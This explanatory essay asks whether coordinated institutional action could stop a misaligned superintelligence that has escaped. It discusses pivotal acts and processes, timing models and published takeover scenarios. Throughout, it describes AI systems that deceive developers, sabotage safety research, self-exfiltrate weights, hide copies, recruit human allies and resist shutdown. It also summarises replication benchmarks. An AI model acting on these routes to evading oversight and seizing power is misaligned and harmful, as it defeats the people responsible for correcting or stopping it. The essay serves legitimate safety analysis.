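# Whether pivotal processes can respond to a misaligned superintelligence that already exists

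## What are pivotal acts and pivotal processes?

A pivotal process is a large change in the course of AI development that many institutions bring about together, each carrying out part of it through laws, treaties or shared technical work. A pivotal act is a change of the same size that one actor brings about in a single action. Both ideas come from debates about how to keep anyone from building an AI system that could destroy or overpower humanity. A treaty might do that, but people have studied much less whether treaties, or anything else as slow, can respond to a system that has already escaped human control.

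A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, including planning and research. It is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. It escapes when it starts running or acting where its developer can no longer stop it at will, for instance on rented or stolen computers in another country.

Escape can lead to loss of control, which researchers define in several ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it when there is "no clear path to regaining control", and also covers cases where people hand over control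 gradually. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier definitions and finds that they disagree on whether control can be regained. It proposes three degrees: deviations that are fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

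Some definitions of loss of control make it permanent, which rules out any useful response in advance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore separates the two cases in Bengio and colleagues' definition: those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. Governments need a plan for responding to the first, while only prevention is useful for the second.

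A decisive strategic advantage would make it impossible. This is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else, whatever they do. Such a lead is relative to the opposition, so, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that could have let someone conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines the term narrowly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is narrow so that people don't call every helpful project pivotal. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not count, because neither would change the danger from AI. Using a limited AI to prevent every hostile superintelligence from arising would count. The entry lists a world government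 that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. In later debate, people have usually added the condition that a single actor carries out the whole act.

The best-known argument that humanity needs a pivotal act is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Yudkowsky argues that the chips that run AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods, so two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five more groups will be able to. In his view, if a careful developer builds only a weak and harmless system, a less careful one will still build the dangerous system some months later. If the strongest actors all held back, he argues, that would give humanity more time, but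 the deadline would remain unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely, everywhere.

So the careful developer, while it still has few rivals, must use its own AI to stop all the others. Yudkowsky's example is "burn all GPUs", in which the AI designs molecular machines that find and destroy the world's graphics processing units, the chips companies use to train and run AI. He does not advocate this. He chose it because it slightly overestimates how much power the task takes, and because every real candidate he knows of is something people are unwilling to discuss in politics.

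Yudkowsky adds that "there are no pivotal weak acts". A pivotal weak act would be one that an AI too weak to harm anyone could carry out, and that would still keep every other group from destroying the world a year later. He thinks none exist because stopping every AI project on Earth takes a great deal of power, and an AI with that much power is dangerous if its goals are wrong.

All of this is meant to prevent a misaligned superintelligence. In *AGI Ruin*, the actor has a powerful AI that does what it should, and no misaligned one exists yet. If a misaligned one comes first, Yudkowsky expects no second attempt. He writes that losing a conflict with it would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. People who hold that only fast, decisive action could work after an escape are applying the pivotal act to a situation for which its best-known advocate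 offered no plan, so they need separate arguments for speed.

### Critch's pivotal process

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, responded to the idea in two essays. In the first, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he accepted that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody has to stop unsafe projects, but rejected the conclusion that the first AGI developer should stop them by force. He argued that a company will develop other surprising abilities on the way to AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who did not believe them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

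He also thought that merely intending such an act does damage. A laboratory that plans to destroy its competitors' hardware has to hire people who are comfortable with that, and such people make poor partners for other institutions and, as the team grows, for one another. When staff leave and talk, competitors learn that the laboratory is prepared to attack their property, fear for their own safety, and hurry to get there first.

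In the second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed reaching a pivotal outcome through a process involving many actors instead of a single act. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and everyday connected devices, becomes far more secure. The system also includes a network of emitters that can fire a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics, at any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI, meaning AI outside anyone's control. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them, and a number of states each installed them on their own territory.

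Critch considered the distributed route safer because it can change the world piece by piece rather than all at once. He also thought it was easier in one respect, because nobody causes alarm by trying to remake the world alone, and no laboratory has to staff itself with people willing to break into other companies. He acknowledged that the route involves "a ton of coordination problems" and did not claim that humanity would solve them. He also asked readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the immune system would be enough.

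Some readers questioned whether the necessary coordination was feasible. One wrote under the first essay that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour pivotal acts have mostly not overlooked governments but are pessimistic about persuading them. In the LessWrong discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, another found it hard to feel hopeful about regulation, given how poorly it goes even in easier cases, but granted that planning a unilateral act makes enemies and frightens people. A third commenter suggested that a plan with less technical ability behind it needs more political ability, and vice versa. Critch welcomed this trade-off, which seems the most useful way to relate pivotal acts to pivotal processes. Burning all GPUs needs technology that nobody has but almost no political agreement, while the immune system needs less advanced technology and a great deal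 of political agreement.

### Who would run the immune system?

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the example sounds gentle only because it is vague. He asked what "way more secure" means, how the "world global dictatorship" operating the emitters would monitor every computer on the planet, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen to speak of burning GPUs to be frank that such things are scary, and that nobody can judge whether Critch has a less scary proposal until Critch makes a less vague one.

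This reply partly misses Critch's main point, because Critch was comparing two ways of reaching an outcome and had set aside whether that outcome would be enough. Yudkowsky's own example is not much more detailed, and he concedes that the machines would have to find the chips in an extremely complicated open environment. But his questions are the important ones for anyone who wants to use an immune system on a real escaped AI, because somebody has to decide what a rogue AI looks like, watch for it, and have the authority to fire on it.

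One commenter, who evidently had experience in hardware security, argued that people can already build systems that are practically impossible to hack by using special-purpose machines with unchangeable code, very few inputs and several separate computers that check one another. Another doubted that a rogue AI detector could be built this way, because stopping rogue AI everywhere takes far more monitoring than people could do by hand, so computers must do most of it. Recognising a rogue AI is hard and requires complex, constantly updated software, which can be hacked. An AI that hacked the detector could stop it from raising an alarm until the emitters no longer mattered.

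The hardware specialist did not settle that point, but asked how the system would tell a rogue AI from human hackers or an intelligence agency. He also suspected that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would in practice be a kind of missile. If so, a false alarm would mean firing a missile at a data centre with no rogue AI in it, and responding to an alarm about a machine in China or Russia would mean firing one at that country. A pivotal process that many states have joined would still face this second problem when the machine is in a state that has not joined.

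### Prevention and response

Critch offered his process as a way to steer humanity onto a safer path ahead of time, yet the emitters do nothing until a rogue AI is running. His first essay supports what he calls Idea A, that humanity should develop tools for destroying hardware in emergencies, and lists "an AGI that has leaked onto the internet" as one such emergency. He objects only to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build these tools. The immune system is preventive in the same sense as a fire brigade, since it is set up before an emergency and used during it.

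This splits the question in two. First, can slow institutions do anything useful if they begin only after an escape? Second, would tools that they agreed on and installed years earlier work when needed? The second depends on how much difference preparation can make, and its answer could be yes even if the first answer is no.

Critch's two reasons also seem weaker once a system is out. Piecemeal change is useful when the worry is that someone will do something rash, but it may be a fatal defect against an opponent that gains strength every week. The argument from fear among rivals loses some of its force, though not all, because the target is now an AI that no company wants loose. A government that learns of another state's plan to disable data centres on its soil still has much the same reasons for alarm as Critch's competing laboratories.

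### Four things that "already exists" can mean

A misaligned superintelligence may exist at its developer without anyone having noticed. Bengio and colleagues report that current models regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes dangerous tendencies harder to find. Audits and inspections might still uncover such a system, but nobody would be responding to it while it remained undetected.

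A misaligned superintelligence may be detected while it is still confined. The developer can then switch it off, and a law requiring the developer to do so can be enforced like any other. The difficulty is that the people in charge may refuse to give up something so valuable, or may act too late.

A misaligned superintelligence may have escaped and still depend on people. Its copies run on machines that the developer does not control, but those machines need electricity, network connections, spare parts and repairs. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. Some of these alone could keep it running in one place. An AI that still depends on people would also have reason not to kill everyone. According to AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might*, an AI that suddenly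 killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself as well.

The superintelligence may instead have escaped and become independent, able to maintain and expand itself without human labour. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a capable enough system could do this without much difficulty. In his example, an AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the proteins, which assemble into a first tiny factory. If he is right, the period in which the AI depends on people could be too short to matter. After that, an embargo or a power cut would not deprive it of anything it needs.

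The following sections are mainly about the escaped system that still depends on people. This is the only one of the four cases in which the developer has lost control but the rest of the world may still have some. The world could lose that control while the system still depends on people. For example, a system that needed power stations for another ten years could become unstoppable within a month if it gained enough influence over the people who run them, through money, threats or persuasion.

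## Why do some think only fast action could work?

The argument for speed combines several claims about how an escaped superintelligence would behave. They come mainly from Yudkowsky, from Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. All three wrote mostly about prevention, so applying their claims to a response after an escape takes some extra steps. The argument goes like this:

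1. The system hides until it is hard to stop.
2. It grows while people deliberate.
3. It adapts to each partial measure against it.
4. A failed attempt to stop it teaches it what people can do, and they may not get another try.
5. Therefore only a quick and complete action works.

### Hiding until it is hard to stop

MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed, predicts that a superintelligent adversary will make itself undetectable or indispensable until it can strike decisively. An AI that showed its intentions early would give people a reason to shut it down. Bostrom also expects a covert stage. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading notes on his work, the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes before acting openly. The Spectator describes a similar story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, in which an AI called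 Sable hides its thoughts from its engineers in its own language, escapes, gathers human followers and funds organised crime.

The premise would be false if systems escaped before they were good at hiding. According to the entry *Treacherous Turn*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because keeping up a web of lies soon gets complicated. That may be true of weaker systems, but a superintelligence would have far more resources for lying.

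In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky concedes that if everyone could see that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need safe premises first, perhaps by getting human allies to rent property and servers in their own names. People could still defeat the AIs if they discovered the plan while this was being arranged.

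If a misaligned superintelligence hides, speed matters only if somebody discovers it while people can still stop it but have little time left. If nobody notices it until nobody can stop it, a quick response fails as surely as a slow one. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* adds that an AI that does not age could be very patient. Its wait would give investigators decades to find it if it began before the AI was secure, but would not help people if it began afterwards.

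### Growing while people deliberate

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) models the rate at which a system's intelligence increases as the skilled effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress speeds up unless recalcitrance also rises.

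Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff, and distinguishes three speeds. If it took decades or centuries, nations could negotiate treaties and try one approach after another. If it took months or years, people would not have time to build new political systems or surveillance regimes, but they could use existing ones. If it took minutes, hours or days, they could do only something very simple or something they had planned in advance. He thinks a slow takeoff is improbable.

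These durations describe the takeoff, which a superintelligence that escapes has already been through, so they do not measure the contestable period. The superintelligence still needs computers, money and influence, which may grow at a very different speed from intelligence. Bostrom's account of what people can do in days, months or decades applies to the contestable period too.

As a rough minimum, MIRI compares a superintelligence to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, and so get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that their technology would not necessarily advance that much faster, because experiments take time. It expects them to get round this partly by planning each test very carefully, and partly by working with tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which allow much quicker experiments.

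The premise would be false if slow physical and commercial steps held growth back for long enough. In her reading notes *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace did not think Bostrom's argument for a fairly fast takeoff held. The discussion under her notes gives some reasons. Cheap hardware and the contents of the internet might give a new AI a sudden boost, but its developers would probably have used both already. A promising project also attracts more effort, but that is much less than contributing as much to its own progress as the rest of the world does. Grace also cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes. These doubts concern the rise to superintelligence, but Kelly's applies at least as well to a system that has to obtain chips and buildings.

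### Adapting to each partial measure

MIRI illustrates adaptation with Stockfish, the leading chess program. It always plays to win, but when an opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another. A superintelligence would do the same in the physical world, where it has far more options than on a chessboard. It could pursue many ways of taking over at once, and only one would have to succeed. On this view, if a government froze some bank accounts or closed one data centre, the system would switch to others.

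But adapting to a loss does not undo it. Stockfish can plan around a missing knight, but it does not get the knight back. The premise holds only if, whenever people take away something the system needs, it can get a substitute before they can take the next thing.

### Getting only one try

Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that humanity gets only one real attempt at artificial superintelligence (ASI). He is writing about building ASI safely, but one of his main examples comes from war. In 1929 France began the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders. France left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its commanders estimated that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give French troops time to move up. The Germans got through fast enough to win, and France had no chance to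 use what it had learned.

He also answers the objection that an invasion is gradual. France could not study the first German battalion and rebuild its defences before the next arrived, even though the battalions crossed the border one after another. Surviving some lost battles also does not mean that a country can fight the whole war again.

Another of his examples suggests how a failed shutdown could prevent a second attempt. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. An emergency measure that brought down communications networks might similarly leave governments unable to send instructions for another attempt.

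Bostrom points out that digital minds could share memories by exchanging files, which supports the idea that failure teaches the system. A billion copies could all know whatever any one of them had learned in the previous hour. But people learn from failures too. If police raided a data centre and missed half the copies, they would still have machines to examine and fewer copies to find. The premise would be false if such failures were survivable and taught people more than they taught the system. People can also practise on weaker AIs beforehand. A commenter under *Irretrievability* argued that the real disagreement is about how much of that experience would carry over, and the essay does not establish this.

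Having only one try is also a reason not to hurry. If a second attempt is impossible, spending ten more days locating the superintelligence's copies may be worth more than acting ten days sooner.

### The timing condition

A response can work only if it meets this condition:

**time to notice + time to agree + time to act < contestable period**

All of these times count from the escape, including the days when nobody knows about it. The time to act runs until the action has taken effect. A response that comes in time meets the condition but can still fail because it is too weak.

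In an invented case, people need 60 days to notice the escape, 30 to agree on a response and 14 to carry it out, or 104 days in total. If the contestable period is 10 days, they finish 94 days too late. If it is six months, they have about eleven weeks to spare, and if it is five years, they have more than four and a half years.

If one government skips the agreement and acts alone, the total falls to 74 days. This doesn't help if the contestable period is 10 days, since nobody notices anything until day 60, and it is unnecessary if the period is six months, since the coalition would also finish in time. The lone government succeeds where the coalition fails only if the period lasts between about 74 and 104 days. That window is as long as the talks, so if they took three years instead of 30 days, it would run from 74 days to more than three years. Acting alone therefore helps most when people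 notice early enough but would then negotiate for a very long time.

In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give one reason to expect delay. Policymakers they meet in Washington often think AI companies have their AIs under control, while people in the industry expect regulation to solve the problem. In an emergency, each group could lose days waiting for the other. Bostrom thinks the upheaval of a takeoff lasting months or years might hinder a well-organised response, or might allow more radical measures than people would accept in calmer times.

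### What delay costs

Suppose the system in the invented case starts with 100 copies and doubles their number every week. After *t* days it has 100 × 2^(*t*/7) copies, if it can get access to enough chips to run them.

| Day | Event | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system escapes | 100 |
| 60 | People notice | about 38,000 |
| 90 | They agree what to do | about 740,000 |
| 104 | Their action takes effect | about 3 million |

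During the 30 days of talks, the number of copies grows by a factor of almost 20. This growth is the main intuition behind the argument for speed. MIRI thinks people regularly underestimate how few doublings it takes to go from undetectable to ubiquitous.

Such growth must level off, because every copy needs hardware. If it continued for another 104 days, there would be about 88 billion copies. Software can copy itself quickly, in Bostrom's words, "to fill the available hardware base", but then it has to find more hardware. If each copy needed eight chips and the system could reach 400,000 chips, it could run 50,000 copies. It would reach that limit around day 63, three days after people noticed it, so the delay for talks would add almost nothing to the total. In practice, growth would probably slow earlier, as the system used up the machines that were easiest to reach.

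Karnofsky expects AIs to raise the limit by earning money, buying or renting more hardware, and finding ways to run more copies on the same chips. After the early doublings, though, the number of copies depends on how fast the system can do those things. Delay would still help the system once the number stopped rising, because 50,000 copies could spend the month of talks recruiting people or securing equipment. The system could also become unstoppable with far fewer copies, only about 270 in this example if the contestable period lasted 10 days.

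Exponential growth alone does not make partial measures useless. If the number of copies doubles every week, removing 90 percent of them sets the system back by about 23 days, and removing 99 percent sets it back by about 47. Removing 90 percent every 23 days would therefore keep the number from growing in the long run. Partial measures fail if the system adapts so that each removal catches fewer copies, or if people cannot keep repeating them.

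### Does the conclusion follow?

The four premises could all be true even if no quick and complete action is available. Perhaps nothing people can do is strong enough to stop an escaped superintelligence, regardless of how many governments take part or how quickly they act. The argument would then rule out human pivotal acts as well as pivotal processes, leaving only prevention or an AI of comparable power on the human side.

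Yudkowsky's own position is close to this. In a September 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that people could already carry out a pivotal act if it did not require superintelligence, but that he knew of none within human power. He was talking about stopping every dangerous AI project, and stopping one escaped system might be easier. Still, anyone who shares his low estimate of what people can do without AI has little reason to think that a government would succeed by acting quickly and alone.

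Alternatively, some human action may be strong enough, such as closing the main server sites before the system had secured others. Supporters of fast unilateral action would then have to show that this could be done without prior agreement. If all the sites were in one country, its government might have the legal power to close them by itself. If they were in a dozen countries, it would need the other governments' consent or would have to use force on their territory. It would also have to close every site, because the system could grow back from any left running. A government can act faster by consulting fewer others, but it will then probably reach fewer of the machines.

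Supporters of pivotal processes can also reply that the stages can overlap. If engineers prepare the shutdown while diplomats are still talking, the 14 days of action fit inside the 30 days of agreement, and the total in the invented case falls from 104 days to about 90. Countries that are ready could start before the others have decided. That would save more time but lose surprise, because the system could move its copies to the countries that were still talking.

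Governments save more time by agreeing before the escape. Years of negotiation then don't count toward the timing condition, and the total in the invented case falls to 74 days, the same as for a government that consults nobody. If the governments had also set up monitoring that let them detect an escape in five days, and then needed one day to confirm it and two to act, they would finish in eight days, soon enough even for a contestable period of 10 days.

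Several of the writers behind the premises favour this kind of preparation. Bostrom says that in a fast takeoff humanity's fate depends on what people have already put in place, and compares the actions still open to them with opening the case that holds a president's nuclear launch codes. MIRI wants the international community to build an "off switch" for advanced AI development. Governments would track the hardware, restrict advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle the plans and chain of command for a shutdown. The switch is mainly meant to halt development before anyone builds a superintelligence, though MIRI thinks it would also help with smaller accidents. Similarly, many states would separately install the emitters in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* long before anyone had to fire one. A fast action can therefore still depend on many governments and years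 of negotiation.

However, prior agreement helps only in situations that planners foresee. France started building the Maginot Line eleven years before Germany attacked, and lost because the Germans came through where French planners least expected them. A superintelligence that had read a published shutdown plan could put its copies wherever the plan did not reach. Officials would then have to improvise, and unless they already had the authority to do so, they would have to negotiate again while the system grew.

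## How long could people still stop an escaped system?

The timing condition is only useful to someone who has a rough idea of how long the contestable period would last, and published scenarios of AI takeover differ by years. They disagree partly about speed. They also stop the clock at different moments:

1. People can no longer erase the system from the world's computers.
2. People can no longer coerce it, because it holds too much military, political or economic power.
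3. It no longer needs people.

The next section covers how long a system would need human labour. The other two end points can come in either order. A weak system could hide too many copies for anyone to find them all, without having any power over people. If the government depended on a strong system, it could be safe even in a few buildings at known addresses. In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Shulman, a researcher, lists "seed AIs we can never exterminate" as one part of a takeover, along with mechanical armies and deals with friendly countries.

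People can stop a system without erasing it. Gruetzemacher accepts containment that leaves a system in existence as long as it cannot operate freely, but warns that it may leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when people relax. People may therefore have to stay on guard indefinitely if they can no longer erase the system, but the contestable period lasts until they can no longer coerce it.

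### Finding every copy

An AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a file that anyone with access can copy. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, puts the weights of a leading model of early 2027 at about 2.5 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. In the story, Chinese spies steal the file in small pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. The spies have years of preparation and an insider's password, but an AI that works inside the company might have equivalent access. Sending the file onward over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about five and a half hours.

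Suppose the system hides *n* copies and investigators have the same chance *p* of finding each one, independently of the others. Then:

**chance of finding every copy = *p*ⁿ**

If investigators have a 95 percent chance of finding each copy, they have a 60 percent chance of finding all of 10 copies, an 8 percent chance with 50 copies, and less than a 1 percent chance with 100. In practice the chances would not be independent, since payments or messages between copies could lead investigators from one to the next. Even so, within days of escaping, a system could probably spread a few dozen copies and become impossible to erase reliably.

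A stored copy does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable chips, and far fewer places have enough of those chips than have room to store the file. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2.5-terabyte model needs 32 of them just to hold the file. Storing each number less precisely could shrink the file to a quarter of its size, which would barely fit on eight chips and leave almost no memory for running the model.

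### Making people unwilling to attack

People could lose the ability to coerce the system before it is able to defeat everyone. In Karnofsky's scenario on Cold Takes, the AIs need safe premises, which he calls an "AI headquarters". There they could build up enough weapons and human allies that people hesitate to attack them, just as people hesitate to attack many small countries today. Outsiders might see the AIs gathering resources and doing some unethical things but still be unsure how dangerous they were.

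Karnofsky thinks AIs with only human-level ability could get this far if there were enough of them. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. But those copies would run on the developer's machines, and a system that had just escaped would start with only the computing power it could rent or steal.

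Nobody could date this end point exactly, because it depends on how much harm people would accept to stop the system. A threat to release a pathogen might deter a coalition that saw the system as a criminal nuisance, but not once the coalition believed the alternative was extinction. Even without making threats, the system could become hard to attack if hospitals and banks came to rely on it.

Systems only somewhat more capable than people may take a long time to reach this point after escaping. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* argues that it is fundamentally easy for an AI to start running without permission but fundamentally hard for it to cause a catastrophe. Causing one requires either a few wildly superhuman actions or many less impressive ones, and taking many actions requires time and gives people chances to notice. A superintelligence might be able to take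 the few superhuman actions, so the argument is less reassuring in that case.

### Four takeover scenarios

*AI 2027* is the most detailed of the well-known scenarios. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs do a growing share of its research. The scenario's pace depends on a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster the company improves its algorithms with AI than it would without it. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

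By then OpenBrain has a misaligned AI, Agent-4, running as 300,000 copies that think about 50 times faster than people. Agent-4 does not try to escape, because the company keeps trusting it with more work, including the design of its successor. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, and in October a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, mainly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

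In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-4 produces Agent-5 in November, and Agent-5 is loyal to it. By December Agent-5 is superintelligent and is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it keeps gaining influence through ordinary lobbying. *AI 2027* describes December as probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. During 2028 an arms race with China gives the AIs a reason to build robot factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to build a joint successor that serves them both, and they present the agreement to people as a peace treaty. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

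In the takeover ending of AI 2027, people lose control three or four months after Agent-4 appears and die nearly three years after it appears. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls this the only realistic ending of the scenario's two. In the other, the company slows down. So even a commentator at an institute known for expecting fast takeovers can find it believable that extinction would come two and a half years after people lose control. Those years would not help people in the scenario, because by then the AIs have captured the institutions that would have to act.

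According to the scenario, AI could plausibly progress about five times faster or slower during 2027 than described. The three or four months would then become anywhere from about three weeks to a year and a half. Politics takes up much of that time, though, and might not speed up along with research.

Neither duration is strictly a contestable period, because no AI escapes. The AI gains power because people keep giving it more. An escaped system that governments knew about and feared would lack much of this help, but it would also be free of the company's monitoring.

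In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), people have considerably less than two years to respond after the AI spreads beyond the company that built it, because the two years include all the research that comes before the takeover. The scenario starts in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. One company uses loops of self-improvement to train a far more powerful successor, U3. The company's staff worry about U3's goals and cannot make sense of its internal reasoning, but they carry on because of commercial and military competition. U3 becomes superintelligent and secretly takes control of the company's systems. It then spreads to rival states and criminal networks, after which closing the company down would no longer be enough to stop it. U3 goes on to engineer a war, release biological weapons and build up industry in hidden bases.

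Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, releases an engineered disease after it has escaped and gathered followers. The disease leaves people more dependent on AI for medicine and labour, until machines can replace them. The story gives the order of these steps but no dates. Sable can already plan better than people when it escapes, so its delays come from work in the outside world, such as laboratory experiments and recruiting helpers.

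In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined whether AI agents outside human control could earn money, for example through online fraud, use it to buy chips, run more copies of themselves and avoid shutdown. It found no decisive obstacle to their doing this on a large scale, and doubted that authorities could easily find hidden clusters of chips. It gave no date for a takeover. In its model, growth depends on income and the supply of chips, and the agents do not have to be superintelligent.

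| Scenario | Start | Stages | End point | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Misaligned Agent-4, September 2027 | Leak and vote, October; Agent-5, November; superintelligence, December; robot factories, 2028; false treaty, 2029 | People lose control after December 2027 and die in mid-2030 | AI speeds up AI research about 50 times |
| Clymer | AIs that can operate a computer, early 2025 | Self-improvement; secret control of the company; spread abroad; war; biological weapons | Takeover after about two years | Self-improvement, with competition discouraging a pause |
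| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Sable escapes; no date | Human helpers; engineered disease; growing dependence on AI | Machines replace people; no date | Laboratory work and recruitment |
| METR's 2024 threat model | AI agents get outside human control; no date | Income; chips; more copies; hiding | Authorities cannot shut down all the copies; no date | Income and the supply of chips |

The durations or order of the steps in these three scenarios are assumed, not measured. A story in which the AI made an early mistake and police arrested its helpers would be just as easy to write. The scenarios are most useful for showing which assumption matters to the length of the contestable period. If research is the slow part, as in *AI 2027*, that period could shrink to weeks as AI gets better at research, but it could last much longer if the slow parts are buying chips and recruiting people.

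### When a takeover might happen

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported that month. His forecast covers when a takeover might happen, but not how long it would take. A takeover that began after the lecture and ended within his three years could take a weekend or most of that period, and governments would need very different plans for each.

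The same goes for the changing forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. In September 2025, he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that his median forecast was 2029. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, he and his co-authors later moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to about 2034, and gave no date for a takeover. A later start does not by itself make the contestable period longer, because the three or four months in which people lose control of OpenBrain's AI could begin in 2034 instead of 2027.

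The start date might still indirectly affect how long the period lasts. By 2034 the world would probably have many more AI chips and robots for a system to seize, which would shorten the period. But governments would also have had eight years to prepare.

### The self-exfiltration window

Self-exfiltration is when an AI copies its own weights off its developer's computers. The "self-exfiltration window" is the short phase that may follow, in which a capable system has escaped but has no backup infrastructure. It might be running on a single rented cluster, with one source of money and no spare copy ready to take over. If somebody shut down that cluster, the system would be gone or would remain only as a stored file with no computer to run it.

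An escaped system becomes much harder to stop as it spreads to more independent sites. Suppose investigators have a 20 percent chance each week of finding and closing any given site. If the system has one site, they have a 20 percent chance of stopping it that week. If it has five independent sites and replaces each loss by the following week, they must close all five in the same week, which has about a one in 3,000 chance of happening. In this example, people lose any realistic chance of stopping the system somewhere between one site and five, while it is still far too weak to threaten a government.

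Few institutions could act within such a window. In the previous section's hypothetical case, people took 60 days to notice the escape, and by then the system would long since have found more sites. Those already watching the machines would be best placed to respond, such as the developer's security staff or a cloud company that can suspend a customer's account without asking anyone. A treaty organisation could act in time only if it had already given someone the authority to act without asking.

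A capable system would also know about the window, and could wait to leave until it had somewhere safe to go. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs can get human allies to rent servers for them while still appearing to work normally for their developer. The window would then have closed before the escape began. It is therefore most useful against systems that escape early, by accident or through bad planning, and least useful against a superintelligence that waits.

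### Can current models survive unaided?

The first AI to escape may be weaker than a superintelligence and improve afterwards, so it matters whether today's models could keep themselves running.

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland et al., 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested parts of this. It divided replication into four abilities: getting resources, copying out the weights, starting copies on new computers, and staying on those computers. Models had up to ten attempts at each task, and the tasks were grouped into 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out past simple security, but they had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and cloud companies run, and setting up copies that would last.

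Those results concern separate skills, which a real system would have to combine. A model with an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each of the four would succeed at all four in a row only 41 percent of the time. It could often try again, but a failed attempt outside a test might alert somebody.

For its more recent *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. It assessed whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission, and keep it going against attempts to stop it. METR concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not make one highly robust.

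A rogue deployment inside a company is easier to stop than an escaped system, because the company still owns the machines and can switch them off once it notices. The finding is still the closest thing to a measurement of the self-exfiltration window. It suggests that the models of early 2026 might have entered the window, but that people would probably have stopped them before it closed. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the result may not hold for the newest models. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Several models did reach real outside systems later in 2026, and a later section covers how quickly people noticed.

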